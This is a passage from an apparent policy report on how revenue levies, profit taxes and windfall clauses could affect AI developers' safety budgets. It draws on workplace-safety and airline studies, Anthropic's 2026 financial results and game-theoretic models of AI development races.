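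Bad management might cause both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed companies' cash for unrelated reasons. The first came in 2004, when Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a one-time tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought home $312 billion. Over the next two years, injuries at companies with foreign profits fell by about 2.4% of the average rate, compared with similar workplaces at companies without them. Injuries rose at companies that had a lot of debt to repay when credit became scarce in 2007 and 2008. When the oil price rose, oil producers' other businesses became safer.

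Each of these comparisons has weaknesses. The oil group had only 19 companies, and injuries at the two groups of companies in the credit crisis were already following different trends. In comparisons of workplaces within the same industry, the fall after the tax cut was statistically significant by only one of two methods. But a shortage of money explains all three events fairly simply, and any other explanation would have to fit all three as well. In the tax and oil cases, the effect was stronger at companies with more debt, as it should be if money was the constraint.

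The effect was modest for such a large sum, however. Injuries fell by 2.4%, while the foreign profits that companies could bring home averaged about 4% of their assets. Cohn and Wardlaw also mention an earlier study by Filer and Golbe that found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. That study was small, and its count of violations found by inspectors would miss dangerous cost-cutting that broke no rule.

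Airlines show a similar pattern, though not among airlines of every size. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with operating margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record, so it probably doesn't just reflect good management making some airlines both more profitable and safer. By this estimate, an airline that lost three percentage points of margin to a revenue levy would have about 3% more accidents.

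Studies before Rose's had found little correlation between airlines' profits and accidents, perhaps because they covered few years and accidents are rare. Rose found no clear link for the largest airlines, and suggests this may be because they have less trouble raising money or because the aviation regulator watches them more closely. The leading AI developers are also large and can raise money, but they have no equivalent of the aviation regulator, so the result for large airlines is only partly reassuring.

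### Profit targets

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines companies that met or just beat stock market analysts' profit forecasts. These companies are more likely than others to have strained to meet the forecast. According to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one in 24 of their workers was injured, compared with one in 27 elsewhere. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the injury rate was still 5% to 15% higher.

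The comparison group included companies that had missed their forecasts. Their workers were safer, even though these companies were presumably in more financial trouble than those that narrowly met their forecasts. Efforts to reach a target could explain this more easily than a shortage of money could. In companies that narrowly met their forecasts, injuries rose with cuts in optional spending and with output per worker, which suggests that managers saved on training and supervision and made people work faster. The study can't prove this, because a busy quarter could also raise profits and injuries.

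Peter Madsen's research on 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 fits the same explanation. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's performance was above or below its goal. A levy might therefore harm safety most at a company that it brings close to missing its target, and not at all at one that is going to miss the target anyway.

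Investors' attention is not harmful in itself. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, and managers of those companies were more likely to discuss safety when presenting results. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel report that earnings targets had a weaker effect on safety where unions were strong, where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts. Governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records. Governments that buy AI services could do the same, which would give developers a reason to protect safety work when money is tight.

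### A direct test with state taxes

The study closest to the question of levies is *Do corporate taxes affect employee welfare?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2023), which uses changes in American states' corporate taxes. These taxes apply to what a company does in the state, wherever its headquarters are. An earlier draft, *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018), covers 13 tax increases and 20 tax cuts between 2002 and 2011. After an increase, the injury rate rose by 6% relative to workplaces in states that had not changed their taxes, and by 9.4% relative to workplaces in counties just across the state border, where economic conditions were similar. Tax cuts had no effect.

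An economist could have predicted the opposite result. The draft describes research in which higher taxes make companies take fewer risks, and a model in which higher taxes make a company produce less and put more effort into safety. Most of these state taxes fell on profit, and a constant profit levy should not change the safety decisions of a purely profit-seeking company. The study is therefore a warning that real managers may respond to a profit tax in ways the formula leaves out.

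The size of the effect is hard to explain, though. The average tax increase was 0.8 percentage points, so a factory with a profit of $10 million would have paid about $80,000 more. It seems unlikely that such a small payment left many companies short of cash. Yet injuries rose by more than twice as much as they fell after the 2004 tax cut, which involved far more money. Managers may partly have been protecting their reported profit, because the effect was strongest at companies that barely met analysts' forecasts. It was also strongest at those with weak unions and poor safety cultures. But the study covers only 13 tax increases and may overstate the effect.

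If the result is right, repealing a levy that had harmed safety might not restore the lost safety work, because tax cuts did not make workplaces safer.

### Mines that hurry when prices rise

More money does not always make a company safer, because whatever brings it in can also make haste more profitable. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines American metal mines when world prices changed. Higher prices led to substantially more injuries and more violations of safety rules. When metal is worth more, a mine gives up more revenue for each hour it spends on precautions instead of digging. But injuries fell when a mine got more cash without a rise in the price of what it was digging.

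A percentage levy on revenue affects a mine as a lower price does. It takes cash, which should make the mine less safe, but it also makes hurrying less profitable, which should make it safer. The second effect was generally larger in the mines, so a revenue levy might have reduced injuries. A constant profit levy would take cash without changing which hours were worth spending on precautions, so it would have only the harmful effect.

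An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides whether to hold back a model for more testing. The mining study supports the earlier calculation that a revenue levy makes such a delay cheaper. It is weaker evidence about how a levy would affect research on dangers that may appear years later, because a developer that slows its releases does not necessarily hire more researchers.

These studies all concern harm to a company's own workers, customers or equipment, and the company bears much of the cost of that harm. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each workplace injury costs an employer about $99,000, yet companies short of money still let injuries rise. Most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on outsiders, so developers would have even less reason to protect spending that prevents it. But many people at AI developers care about safety for its own sake, and they may resist cuts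 more than factory managers would.

### What AI developers reveal about their safety budgets

No leading AI developer appears to have a published, audited figure for its safety spending. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development budget at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. That total covers work on making models more capable as well as safer, so it gives only an upper limit for safety research. It also leaves out the revenue the company gives up when it delays or restricts a model.

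Anthropic's revenue in those six months was about $16 billion, so a 3% revenue levy would have taken about $490 million, equal to 5% of the research budget. If the company had taken the whole amount from research and spread the cut evenly, safety research would have lost 5% of its money. If safety research was a tenth of the research budget and managers had cut it first, it would have lost half. Nobody outside the company can say which example is closer to the truth.

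Developers' promises are equally hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. It disbanded the team in 2024, and no published accounts show how much of that computing power the team received. Independent ratings, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, mainly grade companies on their policies and practices, which can stay the same while the safety budget shrinks.

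*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, that would have been about $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, more than six times what the 3% levy would have taken. Anthropic's total research spending does not show whether it already spends that much on safety and ethical use.

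According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, it is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. The filing does not commit it to a budget for this purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic has reason to do that in a filing meant to attract investors, so the filing may be a poor guide to what the company would do.

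A government that wants to know whether its levy reduces safety spending would need figures from before the levy starts. It could require developers to report their spending on safety staff, outside testing and computing for a year or two in advance. Without these figures, a later fall would be hard to detect, and developers could blame the levy for cuts they had already planned.

### Anthropic's third quarter

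Anthropic's results for the middle of 2026 show how differently two levies can affect the same company. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the revenue and operating results below. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The levies are hypothetical, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
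|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11,600 | 17,000 |
| Operating profit or loss | +974 | −567 |
| 3% levy on all revenue | 348 | 510 |
| Operating result after the revenue levy | +626 | −1,077 |
| 10% levy on operating profit | 97 | 0 |

In the third quarter, a revenue levy at the rate Amodei has suggested would have nearly doubled the company's operating loss if it could not pass the levy on to customers. The company would have owed nothing under a levy on operating profit, whatever the rate.

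The $510 million levy would have doubled Anthropic's loss, but it was only about a third of 1% of the $146.6 billion the company had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic had also just absorbed a larger reduction in revenue, of about $600 million from one quarter to the next, because of price cuts and discounts. The operating loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and the much larger net loss came mostly from an accounting charge. On these figures, the company could have paid the levy without cutting safety work.

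Pressure from investors is a more plausible reason for cuts to safety budgets. Excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before. A 3% levy on revenue would have lowered it to 12%, taking a fifth of the profit by that measure. Managers trying to stop the decline might have looked for savings in work that brings in no revenue.

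The ownership structure should limit this pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that a listing would make the company choose between shareholders' interests and a share structure that kept the founders in control. According to the filing, the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the board. Investors who dislike spending on safety could therefore sell their shares but could not easily replace the managers. Still, Anthropic will probably need to keep raising money, and a lower share price would make that more expensive.

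The risk to safety budgets is greater in the future. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is six times the money it has available. The rest will have to come from future revenue or investors. If growth slowed sharply, Anthropic would still owe those payments, and safety research would be among the costs it could cut. It would then be in a similar position to the small developer that had to find $30 million quickly, and a 3% levy could have a large effect on its safety spending.

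A profit levy would not guarantee the safety budget either. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term computing. Managers who wanted to return to profit could have cut safety experiments to save on computing even without a levy.

### Would investors go elsewhere?

A levy can also make investors less willing to fund a developer. If only some companies sign a windfall clause, investors may prefer those that haven't. The same could happen between countries if only one of them taxes AI. A developer that is careful enough to sign might then have less to spend on safety than a careless rival.

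How much a levy lowers a developer's value depends on how much of that value comes from profits the levy would reach. Suppose investors value a developer at $100 billion, of which $20 billion reflects the chance of a windfall. If the clause would take a tenth of the windfall, as it does from a company earning 2% of world output, the developer's value falls by $2 billion. It then has to sell about 2% more shares to raise the same amount. Investors have many larger reasons to prefer one AI developer to another. The objection is stronger against a revenue levy. If customers bore none of it, a revenue levy would take a fifth of the profit of a company with a 15% margin every year.

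A critic of the windfall clause gives an example that makes the loss look much greater. In it, a moderately risky project returns 20% before tax. Corporate tax at 25% takes five percentage points and a 50% clause takes another ten, leaving investors with 5%, which is probably too little to make the project worthwhile.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the company is in the highest band of the windfall function and cannot deduct the donation from its taxable income. The table shows the same project's return under other assumptions.

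| Clause rate on the project's profit | Donation deductible from tax | Return left to investors |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | Not applicable | 15% |
| 1% | No | 14.8% |
| 20% | No | 11% |
| 50% | No | 5% |
| 50% | Yes, in full | 7.5% |

Only a company with profits above 10% of world output would reach the 50% band. A company with profits of 1% of world output would just be entering the 20% band, and its investors would keep 11% on such a project.

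The example also assumes that investors bear the whole cost of the project. This is roughly right for a data centre, because the company can deduct the cost only over several years, but wrong for research salaries, which it can usually deduct at once. If the company is already in the 50% band and stays there, the deduction offsets the clause and the tax, as it would under any profit levy with a constant rate, so the return is still 20%.

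The example is too optimistic if the company pays the salaries before it owes anything under the clause and earns the proceeds in the top band. For every $100 spent, the owners then bear $75 and keep only $30 of the $120 in proceeds. Investors in a young company would discount this loss heavily, because few companies could earn enough to reach the top band.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer the investment objection by suggesting that a company could pay what it owes in shares. A company that owed $1 billion but was short of cash could issue new shares worth that much to the fund that distributes the donations, and keep paying its safety staff. But this wouldn't make the company a better investment, because existing shareholders would lose as much as if it had sold the shares to somebody else and donated the money.

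The clause could spare new investors by applying only to profit belonging to shares that exist when the company signs. If there are 80 such shares and the company later issues 10 more, a 50% obligation falls to 44.4% of total profit. But a company could keep issuing new shares and buying back old ones until the clause covered hardly any of its profit.

A sounder version would give the fund its shares when the company signs, with a claim that ranks behind the other shareholders'. Later investors would know about those shares and pay less for their own, so they could still expect an ordinary return. The founders and early investors would bear most of the cost. The company would pay no cash when it signed, but it would have to sell a larger stake each time it raised money, including money for safety work.

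## Checking the effect on competition between developers

The calculations so far have treated each developer as if it chose its safety spending without considering its rivals. But a developer that fears a rival may cut its testing to stay ahead, even if the testing would otherwise be profitable. A levy can therefore also affect safety by changing how much a company gains from being first.

Economists and philosophers study races between AI developers with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others do. Nearly everything in this section is derived from simplified models.

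### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models several teams, each trying to build the first very powerful AI. A team's capability is how fast it could work if it took no precautions. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster destroys everything any of the teams hoped to gain.

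Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth about 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth half of 0.5, or 0.25. The follower would therefore cut, and the leader has to lower its own safety to stay in front. If the leader goes down to 0.4, the follower would have to go down to 0.2 to win. Winning and losing are then both worth 0.2 to it, so it gains nothing by cutting and the leader can stop there. The general rule is

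winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. In this example the winner has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, although both teams would prefer a safer race.

Lower enmity makes the race safer, or at least no more dangerous, in every version that Armstrong and colleagues examined. More teams usually make it more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind.

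The follower never wins in this example, but its temptation to cut corners determines how careful the leader can be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people feel this temptation. Players who were behind chose unsafe over safe development more often than those who were ahead. Unsafe choices were frequent even in the version with the highest risk to the players. The experiment varied that risk but not how the players shared the prize, so it does not directly test a levy.

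### Adding a windfall clause

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a clause to this race in which every firm promises to give a share τ of the prize to good causes if it wins. The firms' dislike of this use of the money, d, is measured on the same scale as enmity. When d is 0, they value donations as much as winning the prize themselves, and when d is 1, they think donating the whole prize is as bad as a disaster.

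The clause lowers the value of winning from 1 to 1 − τd. It also multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If the firms in the example pledge half of the prize and d is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Winning is now worth only 0.9 to the leader, but the leader is much more likely to avoid a disaster, so on average it gets 0.65 instead of 0.40. The follower gets 0.47 instead of 0.20.

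Firms may therefore want to sign. In their standard case, Bova and colleagues assume two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. The firms decide whether to sign before they know who is ahead. By the model's formulas, the race without a clause ends in disaster 23% of the time, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If both firms pledge the whole prize, neither has any reason to hurry, so the winner is perfectly safe and each firm gets 1 − d. Signing is then rational if d is at most about 0.4.

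Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from making it safe. With five firms instead of two, the formulas give a 45% risk of disaster without a clause, and a full pledge is rational for d up to about 0.67. Firms would then sign even if they would rather a rival won than see the prize donated. They are also more willing to sign when enmity is higher, or when skill matters less and cutting corners matters more.

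Bova and colleagues also looked at clauses that firms agree on late, once they know who is ahead. The best clause for the leader is then the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe. In the worked example, that pledge is 65%, and the leader gains from such a clause as long as d is no higher than 0.71. A leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe has no reason to sign a late clause.

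They conclude that firms which sign early will rarely want to withdraw after learning where they stand. Their formulas support a weaker conclusion. In the standard case, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead in 56% of races. It is then completely safe without a clause, so it could save money by leaving. Under a full pledge with a d of 0.4, winning is worth 0.6 to the leader, and it would do better without the clause whenever its lead was above 0.3, which happens in 72% of races. In most of these races, its departure would deprive the good causes of money without making anyone less safe, but in 16% of all races it would bring back some of the risk. Whether the leader could get out of its promise depends on enforcement.

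### Why it matters where the money goes

The table repeats the worked example (a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a pledge of half the prize) for firms that differ in how much they like the donations.

| Dislike of the donations (d) | Enmity | Winner's safety | Average payoff to the leader | Average payoff to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
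| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the winner gives away half of its prize and the race is no safer than it would be without the pledge. The pledge halves the value of winning, but it also halves what a firm would lose in a disaster, so the follower has just as much reason to skimp on safety. In the rows above, the follower gets something it values when the leader wins, so it has less reason to overtake. The effect on safety depends on how much of the value of winning a firm would miss if its rival won instead, because the payment itself does not make the winner more careful.

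An ordinary national tax on profits could therefore have no effect on the race. Suppose the companies care only about money, and each gets nothing if it loses or if there is a disaster. Enmity is then 1, and with a lead of 0.2 the winner's safety is only 0.2. A constant tax of 50% doesn't change the winner's safety if the companies place no value on what the government buys. In the first section's example, a levy on a $1,000 billion prize cut both the gap between winning and losing and the winner's loss in a disaster to $500 billion. For these companies, the two effects cancel out. If the loser received $200 billion of the proceeds, it would be only $300 billion worse off than if it had won, which is 60% of the $500 billion that winning is worth. Enmity would then fall to 0.6, and the winner's safety would rise to 0.33.

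A tax can help even if the government wastes the money, provided the developers' leaders also value something that a disaster would destroy but the tax doesn't reduce, such as their own lives. Suppose they value survival as much as the prize. Losing the race would then deprive them of half of what they would have if they won, which is an enmity of 0.5. After a 50% tax on the prize, losing would deprive them of only a third, and the winner's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, the same result as a clause with a d of 0.5.

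In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a similar situation, in which three developers choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each has some value that it keeps whether it wins or loses, and finishing early improves its chance of winning an extra prize. A catastrophe would destroy both. Gan's formulas imply that a levy taking the same share of the kept value and the prize would not slow any developer down, because it would reduce every outcome by the same proportion.

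A levy on the prize alone is different. When Gan cut the prize from half of the total value at stake to a quarter, the developers reduced capability research from 50% to about 8% of their computing, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 49%. A levy of two thirds on the prize that spared everything else would have the same effect, regardless of who received the money. The 75% comes from another group's illustrative scenario, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

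A threshold could therefore help slow a race, because it concentrates the levy on the winner's extraordinary profits. But it also gives developers still below it a reason to postpone safety work. A legislature that chose a threshold to slow the race would also need the loss rules described earlier.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows that paying the loser directly has a stronger effect. In its model, two countries decide when to deploy an AI system that might ruin both of them. The country that waits suffers the same ruin as the country that goes first, so the size of the ruin doesn't affect the choice between waiting and going first. Suppose deployment costs $100 billion and has an 80% chance of success. If the loser gets nothing, each country will deploy once the prize is worth more than $125 billion.

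Suppose a tax with no deduction for costs sends 20% of the prize to somebody neither country cares about. By Tan's formulas, the countries would wait until the prize reached $156 billion. If the same 20% went to the loser, they would wait until it reached $208 billion, which would leave more time for safety research. If the loser got half, neither country would have any reason to go first. Tan presents the windfall clause as a way to share the prize like this. But the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed would pay for good causes, and a losing developer would benefit only to the extent that it cared about them.

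### Rivals outside the levy

Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only after every competitor has signed, so no firm is bound alone. Getting every signature would be hard. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and the chip maker Nvidia, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and outside audits, but Li Gan notes that it is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. All six companies are American, and getting every serious competitor to sign would also require the Chinese developers to join. A tax does not depend on signatures, but a government can tax only the companies under its jurisdiction.

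The reasoning behind the race model also applies when a levy covers only some of the companies. The table gives the winner's safety for the usual lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and levy of half the prize. In the middle column, both companies like what either levy pays for, with a d of 0.2. In the last column, each likes what its own levy pays for but has a d of 0.8 for the other's, as might happen if the companies came from hostile countries that spent the money on their armed forces.

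| Who would pay the levy | Both like how either levy is spent | Each dislikes how the other's levy is spent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both companies | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Only the leader | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Only the follower | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A levy on the leader can make the race safer even if the follower is exempt, as long as the follower would rather the leader's government spend the money than the leader keep it. If the follower would prefer the leader to keep it, the levy makes the follower more desperate to win and the race more dangerous. Two rival countries that each taxed their own developer could therefore end up less safe than if neither did. A levy on the follower alone helps a little in both cases, because it makes overtaking less rewarding.

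These figures assume the levy doesn't slow the company that pays it. If investors preferred companies outside the levy, a taxed leader might lose part of its lead. In the middle column, with only the leader paying, the whole gain in safety disappears if the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.14.

In Li Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves little, whatever the reason for it. If one of the three developers cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low level would lower it to 6%, so one developer acting alone achieves only 27% of that reduction. The model leaves out foreign developers, who might not slow down at all.

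Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a race between two states. Each can pause, or race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. A smaller advantage for the winner reduces how much the states must fear a catastrophe for a pause by both to be stable. But if one state is ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of catching up.

In a race between countries, a national tax would do little to reduce the winner's advantage, because the money would stay in the winning country. An international clause that paid everyone in the world equally could reduce it, since people in the losing country would get a share. Even then, the losing government might worry more about the winner's military power than about its profits.

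### Hidden leads, lost resources and uneven disasters

The rule that safety equals the lead divided by enmity applies only when developers know how far ahead or behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. By their formulas, the risk of disaster in Bova and colleagues' standard case is 23% when both firms know both capabilities, 19% when each knows only its own, and zero when neither knows even its own. In that last case, a clause could not reduce the risk and would only cost the firms money.

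Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any moment in response to each other. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it harder for both to keep to a safe pace. Real developers watch one another's releases and adjust, so this model is probably closer to the present race than one in which firms choose their level of safety once, at the start. A profit levy at a constant rate would not change the firms' choices in this model either, because it would cut their profits by the same proportion at every speed.

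Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the only drawback of safety for a team is lost speed. A windfall clause takes money only after a developer has won the race, while a revenue levy takes it during the race. If the levy reduced every developer's capability by a tenth, the lead in the example would shrink from 0.2 to 0.18. With the follower closer behind, the winner's safety would fall from 0.40 to 0.36.

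*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can do. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on how dangerous AGI is depends on the size of the market. Above a critical size, that effect reverses, and firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off rather than better off. A levy that took resources from every firm should therefore delay AGI, but it could make AGI either safer or more dangerous.

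Even if a levy led developers to spend more on safety, competition might offset part of the benefit. Li Gan tried raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing. The developers responded by shifting computing from customers to capability research, which rose from 50% to 75% of the total. The probability of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%.

The race model also treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone. That fits a catastrophe that kills people everywhere, or an accident after which governments ban the technology, but not an accident that bankrupts one developer and leaves its customers to rivals. If the follower would still have something worth 0.1 after the leader's disaster, it has more reason to let the leader take the risk. The winner's safety then rises from 0.40 to 0.50 without a clause, and from 0.72 to 0.80 with the clause in the worked example.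 Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, similarly find that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience, and that a race to the bottom becomes more likely when the firms' technologies are alike.

Money is only part of the prize, because a developer may also want to decide how people use the technology. If money made up only half of the prize, a developer that pledged half the money would be pledging a quarter of the prize, and safety in the worked example would rise to 0.51 instead of 0.72.

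Some developers also believe they are more careful than their rivals, so they place extra value on winning, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose ruin would cost a developer $1,000 billion, and it puts the chance of ruin at 10% if it wins and 20% if its rival wins. Winning is then worth an extra $100 billion to the developer, and a levy on profits takes none of this.

### Executives who choose the causes

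Larks argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause could make winning the AI race more attractive to AI companies' chief executives. Shareholders own most of a company's profit, and its chief executive has little say over how they spend it. Under a windfall clause, half of the profit might go to causes that the chief executive chooses. Executives could not spend this money on luxuries such as yachts, but many very rich people would rather use it to shape politics and society anyway.

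Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that wins a prize of $1,000 billion. A clause committing 50% of the prize to donations cuts the founder's share from $100 billion to $50 billion, but lets the founder direct $500 billion of donations. The clause makes winning more valuable to the founder if they value directing a dollar of donations at more than 10 cents. For a hired chief executive who owns 1% and directs the same donations, the break-even value is one cent.

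The clause could also make losing worse. Executives at rival companies may own shares in the winner through their pension funds, and the clause would take half of the profit on those shares. The winner would also spend a large sum on causes they might oppose. Bova and colleagues assume that firms dislike the donations equally whoever wins. If each executive valued directing the donations as much as keeping the money but had a d of 0.8 for a rival's choices, the clause in the worked example would lower the winner's safety from 0.40 to 0.31. If directing the money made winning worth 50% more than it was without the clause, safety would drop to 0.26.

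The objection depends on who controls the donations, which the original proposal did not settle. Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* notes that the proposal left open where the money should go. But O'Keefe and colleagues, who wrote the proposal, intended to keep the money out of executives' hands. They wanted a separate body, the distributor, to receive it under the contract, and one of their requirements was that this body be protected from improper influence. A commenter on Larks's post also pointed out that the proposal's sample designs use a trust that the developer does not control.

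Larks replied that no company seemed to have set up a binding trust of this kind, and that if one did, its executives would presumably have a lot of say over the trust's make-up. An independent trust therefore answers the objection only if someone other than the executives appoints the trustees and writes the spending rules. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has been working on a design called the Windfall Trust. It would pay people an income by set formulas, starting with the most economically vulnerable, so executives would have little to decide. By late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate organisation.

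Other commenters suggested giving the choice to the company's board or its shareholders. Larks thought a board would prevent gross misuse but would otherwise defer to management, especially at start-ups whose founders hold most of the votes. Letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings would remove the executives' extra reward. But shareholders who already give to charity could count the donations towards what they would have given anyway, so the clause would make little difference to them.

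Larks's remedy is to name the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. An executive would then gain no influence by winning, and the money would go to the same place whichever company won. This restores the condition that Bova and colleagues assumed, but it doesn't guarantee that the companies will like the beneficiaries. Larks's suggestions include equal payments to everyone in the world, the US government, and a bank account that nobody touches. If developers had a d of 0.2 for the equal payments and 0.5 for the untouched account, the winner's safety would be 0.72 with the payments and 0.60 with the account. The US government would be a poor choice for a race that includes Chinese developers.

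Another suggestion is to pay the investors in all the companies in the race. This is the closest to the sharing in Tan's model, because the losers' owners would receive part of the winner's profit. Larks thinks it would probably break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to weaken competition. A legislature could avoid that problem by collecting the money as a tax and paying part of it to the losing companies, but it would have to persuade voters that AI companies should receive some of the revenue.

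## Choosing the accounting measure and closing the ways round it

A promise to share the winner's profits is worth little if the winner can arrange its accounts to show no profit. The drafters of a levy must choose an accounting measure as its base, and that choice also determines how much of a developer's safety budget is deductible.

| Measure | What it counts | How a company can lower it | Where safety costs appear |
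|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales, before any costs | Let a partner record the sales, or sell AI as part of another product | Nowhere, though delays and restrictions reduce sales |
| Operating profit | Revenue minus the costs of running the business | Overpay related companies | Salaries and tests at once, chips over several years |
| Net income | Operating profit after interest, tax and changes in the value of some assets and debts | Borrow from a related company at high interest | As in operating profit, though larger items may swamp them |
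| Cash flow | Money received minus money paid out | Pay suppliers early and collect from customers late | When the company pays, but pay in shares never appears |
| Market value | What investors think the company is worth | Pay out dividends or split the company | Only as far as investors notice the costs and benefits |

A levy on cash flow comes closest to Brown's neutral tax, because a developer can deduct $100 million of chips for testing in the year it pays for them. But the developer can't deduct pay in shares, because issuing shares uses no cash. If a safety researcher earns $1 million, half of it in shares, the developer can deduct only $500,000.

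O'Keefe and colleagues think a windfall clause based on market value is especially promising, because managers can't easily push the value down without upsetting shareholders. They also point out that a company might owe money in a year when it made no profit. An annual levy on market value would take the largest share from research that is slow to pay off. Suppose the levy is 1% a year, and investors expect a piece of safety research to pay off in ten years. The expected benefit is part of the company's value in each of those years, so the levy takes almost 10% of it in total. It would take only about 1% from work that paid off within a year, if the company then distributed the money.

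### A net loss of $23.3 billion

These measures can differ widely. Nolan reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of it from an accounting charge on the company's convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that the lender may exchange for shares. Suppose investors lend $1 billion and can exchange the notes for ten million shares, worth $100 each. If the share price triples, they can claim shares worth $3 billion, and a company that records its notes at their current value reports a $2 billion loss. This loss comes entirely from the rise in the share price, and no cash has left the company.

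The operating result also depends on how it is defined, since Anthropic's "adjusted" profit excludes share-based pay and the $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The table applies a 10% levy to four accounting measures for the same quarter, in millions of dollars.

| Measure | Result | 10% levy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | About 2,550 | 255 |
| Operating profit before the donation charge | 1,433 | 143 |
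| Operating profit | −567 | 0 |
| Net income | −23,300 | 0 |

The windfall clause sketched by O'Keefe and colleagues uses income before income taxes, which would normally include a charge on convertible notes. A signatory with such notes could therefore report an enormous loss in the year investors realised a windfall was coming.

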